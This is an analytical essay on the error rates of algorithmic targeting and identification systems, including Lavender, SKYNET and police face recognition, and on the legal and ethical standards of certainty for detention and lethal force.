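About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. A senior officer, "B.", said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the person was male. The army assumed that any marked woman was a mistake, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. This check could not catch a wrongly marked man, so results from experiments where reviewers look for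 false matches don't apply to it.

The officers disagreed about how long this went on. One said the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came after two weeks. Another said everyone Lavender marked went into the tracking systems a few weeks later. The 37,000 is the number of people Lavender marked, and nobody has published how many of them the army attacked.

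### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this description. In an April 2024 statement, *IDF Response as Sent to the Guardian*, they denied using artificial intelligence that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

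The IDF sets out its procedures in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (2024), last updated on 19 October 2026. An analyst must identify each target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an assessment of that strike's expected military advantage and civilian harm. A person's presence in Lavender can't be the only basis for treating them as a target. The IDF says such tools make errors less likely, but it gives no error rate for the tools or for analysts working without them.

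The 2024 denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which a senior Unit 8200 officer described a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He also said his unit ranked the results and set the threshold, but stressed that people made the decisions. The 2026 text gives more emphasis to a narrower claim, that the tools don't select targets by themselves. That could be true even if officers approved nearly everything the software suggested.

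Written procedures also don't show what tired officers did in October 2023. The testimony is hard to check because the witnesses are anonymous and no outsider has examined the system or the sample. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used these tools, or how much it combined them with other intelligence.

### What the 10% measures

According to the officers, the check covered only people Lavender had marked. The 10% is therefore the share of marked people who were marked wrongly, or one minus the precision. It is not the share of innocent people whom the system marks, which would correspond to the false positive identification rate (FPIR) of a face search.

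The two figures can be far apart. If 10% of the 37,000 were wrong, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people and correctly marked 33,300. Suppose that it had rated 500,000 people who were not members of an armed group. Its false positive rate would then be:

3,700 ÷ 500,000 = 0.74%

The same system could be wrong about one in ten of the people it marked and still leave more than 99% of non-members unmarked. If Lavender had instead marked 10% of the 500,000 non-members, it would have marked 50,000 of them, more than the total number of people it is reported to have marked.

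Later writing often does not specify which of the two rates it is citing. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarian government, refers to "a 10% identification error margin", which could be either. Neither rate measures how many militants Lavender missed.

The 10% figure is also imprecise. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone would give a margin of about 3.4 percentage points either way, so the estimate would range from roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people wrongly marked out of 37,000.

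A more serious problem is that the checkers may not have had an independent way to know the right answer. In a NIST test, the identities of the people in the photographs are mostly known from independent records. Intelligence staff presumably compared Lavender's result with other intelligence about the same person, some of which may have been among Lavender's inputs. If an informer had wrongly named someone as a fighter, both the software and the checker could have repeated the mistake, and the result would have been counted as correct.

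### Definitions, cut-offs and borrowed phones

The 10% figure depends heavily on who counts as a member of Hamas. +972 Magazine says the sample measured "affiliation with Hamas" but elsewhere treats the 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer or a clerk could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted many civilians as correctly identified.

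A lower cut-off for marking people as targets usually means lower precision. B. said that on days with too few targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The number of marked people kept changing and peaked at 37,000. The published accounts don't establish that the checked sample used the cut-off that produced 37,000 names, so multiplying the sample's error rate by 37,000 is risky.

A phone can also lead to the wrong person even when the system has correctly marked its owner. According to B., militants often gave their phones to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", and this caused most of Lavender's mistakes. The sample would have included such errors only if the checkers had found out who was carrying each phone, and the phone could still change hands before the strike.

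The table shows how much each of these could matter. Every row after the first changes one thing, using made-up numbers.

| Assumption | Wrong people among 37,000 | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reported 10% applies to everyone marked | 3,700 | 10% |
| A further 15% worked for the Hamas government but were not fighters | 9,250 | 25% |
| The 10% applies only to the 20,000 highest-rated people, and 30% of the other 17,000 were wrong | 7,100 | 19% |
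| 5% of the correctly marked people had passed their phone to someone else | 5,365 | 14.5% |

These problems could also occur together. The reported 10% is best treated as the result of one internal check under unknown conditions. The true figure was probably higher, since a stricter definition, a lower cut-off and borrowed phones would all raise it.

### From a marked man to a bombed house

The officers said that the army usually attacked people marked by Lavender when they were at home. A tracking system called "Where's Daddy?" alerted an officer when a marked person seemed to have entered the family house. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function, but did not confirm any other technical details.

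It also explains why phone tracking is a weak basis for a strike. Location estimates from nearby mobile masts are too imprecise to place somebody in a particular building, and damaged networks and power cuts in Gaza made them even less precise. People in a war also change phones and numbers often.

According to the officers, the army sometimes struck a house when the target was not there, because nobody had checked in real time. In *‘NAZA’*, an article about their documentary film of the same name, Abraham and Szor (2026) write that the target turned out to be absent "in many cases", but they give no count. They interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. They argue in the film that the killing of civilians was deliberate. If so, many of these deaths would not be errors in the army's own terms.

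Even perfect identification would have changed little for the other people in these houses. One officer gave the example of a Hamas member at home with ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs 100 such houses, killing everyone inside, and 90 of the 100 marked men are militants. Then 90 of the 1,100 dead are militants, about 8%. If Lavender had marked only militants, the share would be about 9%.

Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The IDF denies using such fixed allowances. Whether they would have been lawful is a separate question from how often the system was wrong, but under such allowances most of the people killed could be civilians even if the system were "90% accurate".

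Choosing people faster also produces more mistakes, even if the error rate stays the same. In earlier wars, officers investigated a few dozen senior commanders one by one, and a 10% error rate would have meant a handful of wrong people. The Israeli army reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014 (Ben Daniel, 2026, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*). That total includes buildings as well as people. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the army used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy.

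Some of the officers defended the approach. One of them, B., trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right, but testing that would require an error rate for grieving soldiers' choices too.

### Face recognition at Gaza checkpoints

Israel has also used face recognition in Gaza, mainly to decide whom to detain, as far as is publicly known. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that cameras scanned the faces of Palestinians at checkpoints as they fled south. The military used software from the Israeli company Corsight and, for some searches, Google Photos. One officer told the newspaper that the technology had sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants.

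In the best-known case, soldiers took the poet Mosab Abu Toha out of a crowd in November 2023 as he was trying to leave Gaza with his family. He said they beat and interrogated him, and they released him after two days. According to Israeli intelligence officers, cameras had identified his face and a program had then found his name on a list of wanted people. The face match was therefore apparently correct, and any mistake was in the list.

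There are no public figures for how many faces were scanned, the match threshold, the size of the gallery or how many false alerts occurred, so the officer's "sometimes" can't be turned into a rate. London's police publish a log for their cameras, but there is no equivalent for Gaza. Conditions for facial recognition were probably hard, with crowds of exhausted people and dust on their faces.

### SKYNET

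A decade before Lavender, the US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to find al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan using phone records. Its slides, *SKYNET* (NSA, 2015), date from June 2012 and were leaked three years later. Unlike anything published about Lavender, they describe a test that measured both false alarms and misses.

The analysts had records of about 55 million phones, and for each one they calculated some 80 features of how its user travelled and made calls. They had seven phones that they believed couriers used. In each round of the test, they left out one of the seven, trained the software on the other six and on ordinary phones, and then checked how highly it ranked the phone they had left out. They assumed that 100,000 randomly chosen phones belonged to innocent people.

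The software wrongly flagged 0.18% of ordinary phones when the cut-off was set to miss half of the couriers. Adding training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" reduced that rate to 0.008%. In a population of 55 million, 0.18% is about 99,000 people, as Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) points out, and 0.008% is 4,400.

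Suppose that 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, and that the software found half of them. At the lower false alarm rate, it would flag 500 couriers and 4,400 other people, a precision of about 10%. At the higher rate, the precision would be 0.5%. SKYNET's best false alarm rate is about 90 times lower than the 0.74% calculated for Lavender, but most of the people it flagged would still not have been couriers, because couriers are much rarer than members of Hamas.

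The analysts also cited as a sign of success that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already under NSA surveillance, when a random selection would have included fewer than one on average. This suggests that the software had learned something, but the overlap shows only that other analysts had also found those phones interesting, not that their users were couriers.

Of the phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score belonged, according to the slides, to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda, which he has denied. A reporter who travels to conflict areas to meet militants may well have travel patterns similar to a courier's.

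Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the test in 2016. Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* quotes his objection that there were very few known terrorists to learn from, and that results would be "ridiculously optimistic" if the NSA had trained and tested on the same records. The second point is only partly fair, since the analysts left each courier out of the training data in turn. It is unclear from the slides whether they also tested on ordinary phones that had not been used in training.

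Seven couriers are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Finding three or four of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 90%. The seven may also have been unusual, because the NSA had already found them.

The slides also do not show that anyone died because of SKYNET. They describe an experimental search for phones worth watching, and SC Magazine said the claim that the algorithm was killing thousands of innocent people was probably wrong.

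### The Kabul strike

People make similar mistakes without such software. On 29 August 2021, during the US evacuation of Kabul, an American drone killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. US forces had watched Ahmadi for about eight hours and concluded that he was preparing an attack for the local branch of Islamic State.

U.S. forces had been looking for a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul, and Ahmadi was driving one. General Kenneth McKenzie acknowledged the mistake 19 days later, in a briefing that U.S. Central Command (2021) published. The error resembles Lavender's more than that of a face search, because U.S. forces had inferred who Ahmadi was from his car, his route and what he seemed to be doing, rather than confusing his face with another man's.

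The Air Force inspector general, Sami Said, reviewed the strike and interviewed 29 people. According to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), he blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes, so once the team suspected Ahmadi, his ordinary errands could look like preparations for a bombing.

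Said found no violation of the law and, as The Intercept (2021) reports, did not recommend disciplining anyone. The full report is classified, so outsiders can't tell how strong the intelligence had seemed at each stage. Said concluded that the compressed timetable had made careful analysis difficult, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, although McKenzie had said the strike was not rushed.

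Eight hours is far longer than the 20 seconds that B. described, so the Kabul case suggests that giving officers more time would not catch every error, particularly if they spend it collecting signs of guilt. The case can't show whether people or software err more often, because it is a single example and came to light only because the victims could be identified.

### Who were the dead?

Calculating an error rate for strikes would require knowing who was killed and whether each person was a fighter. Someone wrongly arrested may eventually produce an alibi, and prosecutors may drop the charges, but a dead person can't contest the identification, and relatives may have no way to find out why the strike happened.

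The total number of deaths in Gaza is less disputed than it was. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 by February 2026, and Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a figure of around 70,000 in January, according to Ben Daniel. He adds that the army's deputy chief of staff described all of the dead as "terrorists". If everyone killed counted as a terrorist, the error rate would be zero however the army chose its targets. That description contradicts testimony from the army's own officers, who said that strikes on homes killed mostly women and children.

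*When Military Targeting of Hamas Combatants Was Misrepresented as Genocide* (2024), which defends Israel's conduct, also says that the lack of reliable mortality data makes it hard to evaluate the accuracy of Israeli targeting. For long periods, neither side in the war published an estimate of how many fighters had died.

Even a reliable count of dead fighters and civilians would not give Lavender's error rate. A civilian may have died because the system marked them, because they lived with someone it had marked, or in a strike that had nothing to do with it. Telling these cases apart would require the list of marked people, the reason for each strike and independent evidence about each person's role. If the army recorded people as militants because Lavender had marked them, its records would overstate the system's accuracy.

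## What error rate could be acceptable when the result is detention or death?

No single error rate would be acceptable for every use, because the same mistake can delay one person by a few minutes and lead to another's death. If wrongly detaining someone is ten times as bad as failing to detain the right person, officers should act only when they are at least 91% sure that the particular person is the right one. Neither police law nor the law of war sets such a threshold. The United Nations and the Red Cross hold that machines should not choose people to attack at all.

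### Certainty for a stop or an arrest

In the United States, an officer needs *reasonable suspicion*, based on specific facts that point to a crime, to stop somebody briefly. An arrest requires *probable cause*, which is a higher standard. Immigration officers who arrest someone without a warrant need a "reason to believe" that the person is in the country unlawfully, which courts treat as much the same as probable cause. In England and Wales, police need reasonable grounds for suspicion to arrest someone, and the arrest must be necessary, for example to protect somebody or to allow a prompt investigation.

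In Maryland v. Pringle (2003), the US Supreme Court declined to define probable cause as a percentage. Police had found cocaine in a car with three men in it and arrested all three when nobody admitted owning it. The court upheld the arrest of one of them, Pringle. If exactly one of the men had been guilty, the average probability of guilt would have been one in three, but the ruling doesn't set that as the threshold, because the court thought all three might have known about the drugs.

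A flexible standard lets a judge weigh facts that a fixed percentage can't account for. It also lets police treat a face match as stronger evidence than it is until a court rules otherwise. The Kentucky ruling against arrests based on an uncorroborated match addresses the kind of evidence police need but doesn't set how accurate the match must be.

Any acceptable error rate would have to account for uncertainty about guilt as well as identity. If a match is 90% likely to be right, and the person in the image is 80% likely to have committed a crime, the suspect is only 72% likely to be guilty.

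### Certainty in war

The law of war requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and to attack only fighters and military objects. Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, they must treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt". Under Article 57, they must do everything feasible to verify a target, and must call off an attack if the target turns out not to be military.

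The protocol binds 174 states. The United States and Israel are not among them, as *Sources, scope and application of the law on legitimate targets* notes. But many of the protocol's rules also count as customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty.

From 2015, the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual stated that there was no legal presumption of civilian status. In July 2023 the department reversed this position, and commanders must now presume that a person is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The department also added a passage on feasible precautions to verify targets, and it describes the update in *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, published by Just Security. In a post in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* series, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts question whether customary law requires this presumption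 and whether adopting it was wise. Lawfare points out that the presumption's practical effect depends on what is needed to overcome it.

A literal reading of Article 50 would forbid an attack whenever any doubt remained about whether the target was a civilian. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue that states have never fought that way. The delegates who drafted the article also rejected amendments that would have specified when the presumption of civilian status ends, such as when a person is about to commit a hostile act.

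Armies and courts have instead used verbal labels. *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), by the military lawyer Michael Schmitt in Articles of War, lists several, none of which has a number attached. A US rules card for Iraq required "reasonable certainty", and the policy for US counterterrorism strikes required "near certainty". The British manual refers to "substantial doubt". In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed the target was a combatant.

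Schmitt opposes a fixed threshold because he thinks the tolerable amount of doubt should rise with the value of the target and fall with the harm a mistake would do. He and Schauss express their approach in formulae, but they warn against applying these mechanically and decline to say how much certainty is enough. Other reasons for avoiding numbers are less principled. Commanders can rarely measure the probability that they are right, and publishing a figure would reveal how many civilians an army was prepared to attack by mistake.

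A program can't apply a standard like "reasonable certainty" without a numerical cut-off, so somebody has to set one, even if no lawyer ever sees it. Vestner argues in *The Law of Targeting’s Mechanisation and Objectivisation* that artificial intelligence is making the law of targeting more mechanical.

### The cost-ratio rule

A simple rule from decision theory connects the required certainty to the harm at stake. Let p be the probability that this person is the right one to act against. Let W be the harm of acting against the wrong person, and M the harm of failing to act against the right one. Acting has an expected harm of (1 − p) × W, and holding back has an expected harm of p × M. Acting is better only if p × M is larger than (1 − p) × W, which means:

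p ÷ (1 − p) > W ÷ M

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that W is ten times M, p must exceed 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.91. The table gives the threshold for other ratios.

| Harm of acting wrongly ÷ harm of failing to act | p must exceed | Wrong people per 1,000 acted against, at that limit |
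|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% | 750 |
| 1 | 50% | 500 |
| 10 | 91% | 91 |
| 100 | 99% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 |

A low ratio can be reasonable. Police who are looking for a dangerous man and only want to glance at people's identity cards could check three innocent people for every correct match. The 90% accuracy reported for Lavender means nine correct identifications for every wrong one, so it would narrowly fail a stricter test of ten to one even if the figure were reliable.

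How many times worse one error is than the other is a moral judgement, so it can't be measured. But the rule can show what ratio a policy implies. An army that attacks people when it is 80% sure they are fighters is treating killing a civilian as at most four times as bad as sparing a fighter.

In *Killing in the Fog of War*, the legal philosopher Haque (2012) rejects pure balancing of this kind. If letting an enemy commander escape would do 20 times as much harm as killing a civilian by mistake, the rule permits an attack at any p above 4.8%, so soldiers could kill someone who was 95% likely to be a civilian. Haque would forbid this by requiring soldiers to reasonably believe that a person is a combatant before deliberately killing them. Beyond that requirement, the certainty needed depends on the harm that errors would cause, and killing counts as worse than failing to prevent deaths.

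*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replies that the floor should depend on the evidence, not on what the soldier believes, and should require a preponderance of it, which usually means more likely than not. It also argues that once the floor is met, giving extra weight to killing counts the same consideration twice. But a floor of 50% is low. If everyone an army attacked were just over 50% likely to be a combatant, almost half of them would be civilians.

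The harm of holding back also depends on the alternative, so acting immediately is harder to justify when it is easy to find out more first. Suppose that W is 100 for six months of wrongful detention, and M is 10 if a guilty fraud suspect escapes for good. The ratio of W to M is ten. But if police can spend a day checking whether the suspect was in the state at the time of the fraud, and she is unlikely to flee, the harm of waiting may be only 0.1. The ratio is then 1,000, and arresting her before the check would require p above 99.9%.

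The duty of feasible precautions in Article 57 works much the same way. In *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, Voss gives the example of an analyst who requests electronic intelligence from the same coordinates because an image is blurry. Voss observes that scholars have paid far more attention to how certain a commander must be than to the analysis behind that certainty.

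### Why a system's precision is not p

Precision is an average over everyone a system flags. It can differ greatly from the probability for one person given everything known about that person, which is the probability used in the rule.

Suppose a system flags 1,000 people. It correctly identifies 792 of the 800 with high scores, but only 120 of the 200 with scores just above the threshold. Its overall precision is 91.2%, which just passes a ten-to-one test, but its precision for the lower-scoring group is only 60%.

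Counting each missed person as 1 unit of harm and each wrong person as 10, the choices compare as follows:

| Policy | Wrong people acted against | Right people missed | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act against nobody | 0 | 912 | 912 |
| Act against all 1,000 | 88 | 0 | 880 |
| Act against the 800 with high scores | 8 | 120 | 200 |

Acting against everyone is barely better than doing nothing and far worse than acting only on high scores. An agency that looked only at overall precision would miss this.

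The probability p that a matched person is the one sought depends on more than the match score. Robert Dillon lived far from the restaurant, so p was much lower for him than for a local man with the same score.

### Reversibility, bystanders and repeated use

W is smaller when someone can quickly correct a mistake. Angela Lipps's wrongful detention lasted roughly 400 times as long as Alvi Choudhury's. Police can therefore lower the certainty they need by checking an alibi immediately after an arrest, although even a short detention does harm, particularly if it begins at gunpoint. Deportation is harder to undo, since a person may lose a home or face danger before the government admits its mistake, and a military killing is irreversible.

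Bystanders change the formula itself, because an attack harms them whether or not it hits the right person. If B is that harm, acting is better only if:

p > (W + B) ÷ (W + M)

With W at 10 and M at 1, a B of 0.5 raises the required certainty from 91% to 95.5%. Once B reaches 1, the same as M, even complete certainty isn't enough. A perfectly accurate identification can't justify bombing a house if the expected harm to the family outweighs the benefit of killing the man. The law covers this under a separate rule, *proportionality*, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Schmitt therefore treats it separately from how sure an attacker must be about the target.

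Some error is almost inevitable if a decision is repeated enough times. At 99% certainty per person, the chance of at least one wrong identification in 100 independent decisions is 63%, and 10,000 decisions produce 100 wrong identifications on average. Repetition alone doesn't change the required certainty p, because the benefits add up too. But p must be higher if the harm grows faster than the number of errors, for example if a neighbourhood stops helping the police after several wrongful arrests.

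Repeated use can also lower p. A unit that has to produce 100 names every day will start with the people it is surest about, then move on to people it is less sure about. Its average precision may still be high when most of the latest names are wrong.

### The case for matching the human record

One position accepts a system if it makes fewer mistakes than the people who would otherwise decide, because refusing it would mean more innocent people imprisoned or killed. A family whose house an army has bombed by mistake gains nothing from knowing that a human analyst chose the target.

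Machines could certainly improve on the human record. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 air strikes by the US-led coalition in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. According to Just Security, they found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Many of these civilians seem to have died because flawed or outdated intelligence led the coalition to mistake them for fighters, but some were near a genuine target, so the figure isn't an error rate for identification.

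Technology could reduce such mistakes. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, criticises how Israel reportedly used these systems but concludes that, under some conditions, face recognition can help armies identify individuals more accurately and obey the law. According to RUSI's analysis, machine learning could combine many kinds of intelligence into a fuller picture of a target, but analysts should look for corroboration unless the certainty is near 100%, "and hopefully even then".

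However, a system can be more accurate than people and still not be accurate enough. If officers are right about 80% of the people they choose and a system is right about 88%, the system is better, but under a ten-to-one ratio neither should be choosing anyone without further evidence.

The comparison also fails if the system changes how many people are chosen. Suppose analysts used to pick 50 people and were wrong about 20% of them, or 10 people. A system that picks 5,000 with an error rate of 5% is wrong about 250. It also finds 4,750 of the right people. That may be a good argument for attacking or detaining more people, but it doesn't show that the system harms fewer innocent ones.

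How good a system looks also depends on which people it is compared with. It can easily outperform a tired officer who has a minute per case. A fairer comparison would be with the best procedure the agency could afford, which might be careful analysts using the same software. In war, nobody outside the armed forces has the data to make either comparison.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, disagrees with the optimists. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says that the most technologically sophisticated recent conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" and no better outcomes for civilians. This is a reason to doubt the optimists' promises, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the technology. If RUSI is right that Israel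 used its tools mainly to go faster, an army might still be able to use them more carefully.

### The case for a stricter standard

A second position is that machines should meet a much higher standard than people, because a faulty algorithm makes mistakes wherever an agency installs it, while a careless officer makes them in only one town.

An identification algorithm's mistakes are also correlated. Imagine a city with 20 checkpoints, each of which wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. If the checkpoints rely on 20 guards whose errors are independent, about 18% of innocent people who pass through all 20 will get at least one false alert, and hardly anyone will get more than two. If the checkpoints all use the same algorithm and the same photographs, then in the extreme case 1% of innocent people get a false alert at every checkpoint and the rest get none. The average is 0.2 false alerts per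 person in both cases. But in the second case, a few people can hardly leave home without being flagged, and checking them again at another checkpoint won't correct the mistake.

Errors can also fall unequally on different groups. At a threshold of 0.80, the British police algorithm's false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women. If one search in four is for somebody in the gallery and the system finds 99% of them, a match is 99.7% likely to be right for a white woman and 77% for a Black woman. Under a ten-to-one ratio, that threshold is strict enough for white women but much too lax for Black women.

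In war, men may be at greatest risk. *Targeting people* (2019), a paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, criticises *signature strikes*, which are attacks on unidentified people whose behaviour fits a pattern. It cites the concern that the categories behind these strikes weaken the protection of civilian men of "military age". It also argues that even detecting a gun would not be enough to make the person holding it a valid target.

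Andersin also warns that a misleadingly high confidence score can make a commander less willing to question the system. In Articles of War's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, she suggests limiting the role of such software where civilians are present and slowing down the decisions.

Much of this position follows from the cost-ratio rule, without any special principle about machines. If one false record leads to five wrongful detentions instead of one, W is five times as large, so a ratio of 10 becomes 50 and the required certainty rises from 91% to 98%.

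But that also means the stricter standard shouldn't apply only to machines. People's errors correlate when they share a prejudice or a briefing, as in the Kabul strike, where a whole team came to believe that an aid worker was preparing an attack. Analysts who all rely on one informer can be as badly wrong as one algorithm.

Holding a system to a stricter standard than an officer can also do harm. Suppose the law required 99% certainty from a system but only 80% from an officer. An agency whose system was 95% accurate would have to leave identification to officers who might be wrong about one person in five. One remedy is to raise the standard for officers. Another is to require the officer and the system to agree. This would usually reduce false accusations, though by less if the officer defers to the software, but it would also miss more of the people being sought.

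### The case against any error rate

The third position is that no level of accuracy could justify letting an algorithm choose whom to kill. It rests on two arguments, about what machines can do and what people owe each other.

The practical argument is that a person's legal status depends on context that sensors can't capture. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected from attack if he wants to sell them for himself, but he can lose that protection during the theft if he is taking them to help the enemy. A camera might not show which motive he has.

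A person's status as a lawful target can also change within seconds. A soldier laying down his gun to surrender may look much like one about to raise it and shoot, and a wounded soldier is protected as soon as he can no longer defend himself. The ICRC concludes that such judgements "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae or numerical values".

This argument would weaken if machines became better at reading context, which people also misread, but the argument from principle would remain. In a position statement, the ICRC (2022) objected to replacing human decisions about life and death with machine processes. One of its experts said that weapons aimed at people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal of the UN disarmament office said,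 "Some decisions must forever remain with the human being", as quoted in The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Suppose an army knows that 95 of the 100 men in a village are fighters, but not which ones. The probability p that any one of the men is a fighter is 0.95, which passes a ten-to-one test. But if the army killed one of them on that basis, its only evidence about him would be that he lived there. Many people would say that it owed him an individual judgement.

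Even if all evidence is statistical, the word of a witness who is right nine times out of ten differs from the 95% figure for the village. The witness would probably have said something else if the accused man were innocent, whereas the 95% would be the same even if a particular man in the village were innocent. By this test, a good face match is evidence about an individual, because a different face would probably not have matched. A rating based on a man's contacts and changes of phone is closer to the village case, although it depends partly on what he has done. The objection therefore has more force against software that infers who is a fighter than against software that recognises a known one.

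Existing law creates a harder problem for the principle. An army may shell a barracks without considering each soldier inside, because combatants are lawful targets by status. The army owes them at most a human decision that they belong to the enemy's forces and have not surrendered or been disabled.

Lawyers disagree about which members of an armed group are lawful targets. Schmitt and Schauss think any member is, while the ICRC's guidance includes only members with a continuous combat role. A system that marked a group's accountant as a target would be correct under the first view but not the second, so the same list of names could have two different error rates.

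Following the principle may also lead to more deaths. Suppose that human analysts wrongly killed ten civilians in a given number of attacks and a machine would have killed five. Insisting on the analysts would then mean accepting five more deaths. Defenders can say that the principle justifies those deaths, or that cheap and accurate killing would lead to more killing overall. They can't use the practical argument, because in this example the machine kills fewer civilians.

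Finally, a person can approve a target without exercising judgement. The ICRC's proposed ban covers weapons that select and attack people without further human intervention, and its paper does not cover software that advises a human decision-maker. Lavender would fall outside the ban if an officer approved each name, even in 20 seconds. A principle that requires human judgement should also rule out such approvals, so it needs to specify what the officer must examine.

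Indiana's law and the Detroit settlement apply a weaker version of this principle to detention. Both require evidence other than the match, no matter how accurate the algorithm is. This rule is easier to defend than a complete ban because police can still use a correct match.

### Where the positions part

The first two positions differ mainly over whom the errors affect. Suppose officers detain people from two groups of equal size, and an agency could replace the officers with either of two systems that detain the same number of people.

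| Who decides | Wrongly detained, group 1 | Wrongly detained, group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| System A | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| System B | 2 | 58 | 60 |

Someone who cares only about the total would prefer either system to the officers. System A treats the groups very unequally, but both are better off than before, so rejecting it to protect group 2 would harm group 2. System B, however, protects group 1 partly at group 2's expense. A strict standard is most convincing against systems like B, but no one can tell from an overall error rate which kind an agency has.

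Better data on the mistakes people and machines make would settle part of this dispute, since both sides care about how many people a system harms and who they are. The disagreement with the third position would remain, because it depends on whether a person is owed an individual judgement even when a machine would make fewer mistakes.

For lethal force, the third position doesn't yet have the drawback its critics describe, because no published evidence shows that any system for choosing people to attack makes fewer errors than careful analysts. No such system has been publicly shown to meet even the most permissive of the three standards. Police systems are easier to assess because a force can record the outcome of each stop. On average, the alerts in the Met's 2026 log would pass a test far stricter than ten to one.

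### Current policy on weapons that select people

The ICRC says armed forces now use autonomous weapons mostly against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians and under human supervision. Mines are an exception, since they are simple autonomous weapons that anyone can set off. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans weapons whose effects users can't predict and weapons that target people directly. For all others, it would limit their targets, area and length of use, but it does not propose a maximum error rate.

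In August 2026 the heads of the UN and the ICRC, Guterres and Spoljaric, jointly warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". They urged governments to open treaty negotiations in November at a conference on the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons.

The conference didn't agree to that. It works by consensus among 128 states, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The US preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the outcome, while the Swiss government, whose ambassador had chaired the meeting, called it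 a "significant step forward". A group of government experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding.

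## How should a system be tested when use differs from the test?

An agency should test its own system, with its own cameras, gallery and staff, and keep testing once the system is in use. Results from elsewhere can be badly misleading. Two studies tested the same police face recognition software at the same threshold. One found that it missed 11% of the people it should have recognised, and the other found that it missed 49%.

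### Four ways in which use can differ

Engineers call a difference between test conditions and actual use a *distribution shift*. The difference may be in the images, the people, the share of searches for people who are in the database, or how people behave, and each affects different error measures.

A change in the images mainly raises the FNIR. During a trial in Cardiff in August 2022, extreme heat made the police cameras malfunction, and staff hurriedly replaced them with one camera. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, reports that faces in the new footage were smaller and turned further from the camera, and that the system recognised far fewer people until the testers changed its face detection settings. Poor images can also raise the FPIR. When the testers loosened the settings for footage from London, the software detected more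 faces, but some were poor-quality images that were more likely to match the wrong person.

The overall FNIR and FPIR are averages across groups, so both can change when the mix of people searched changes. In a later test of software from the Israeli company Corsight, described below, the FPIR at one low threshold was 3.52% for Black volunteers, 0.71% for Asian volunteers and 0.12% for white volunteers. At those rates, the overall FPIR would be about 0.5% in a crowd that was 80% white, 10% Asian and 10% Black, and 2.3% in one that was 60% Black, 20% Asian and 20% white.

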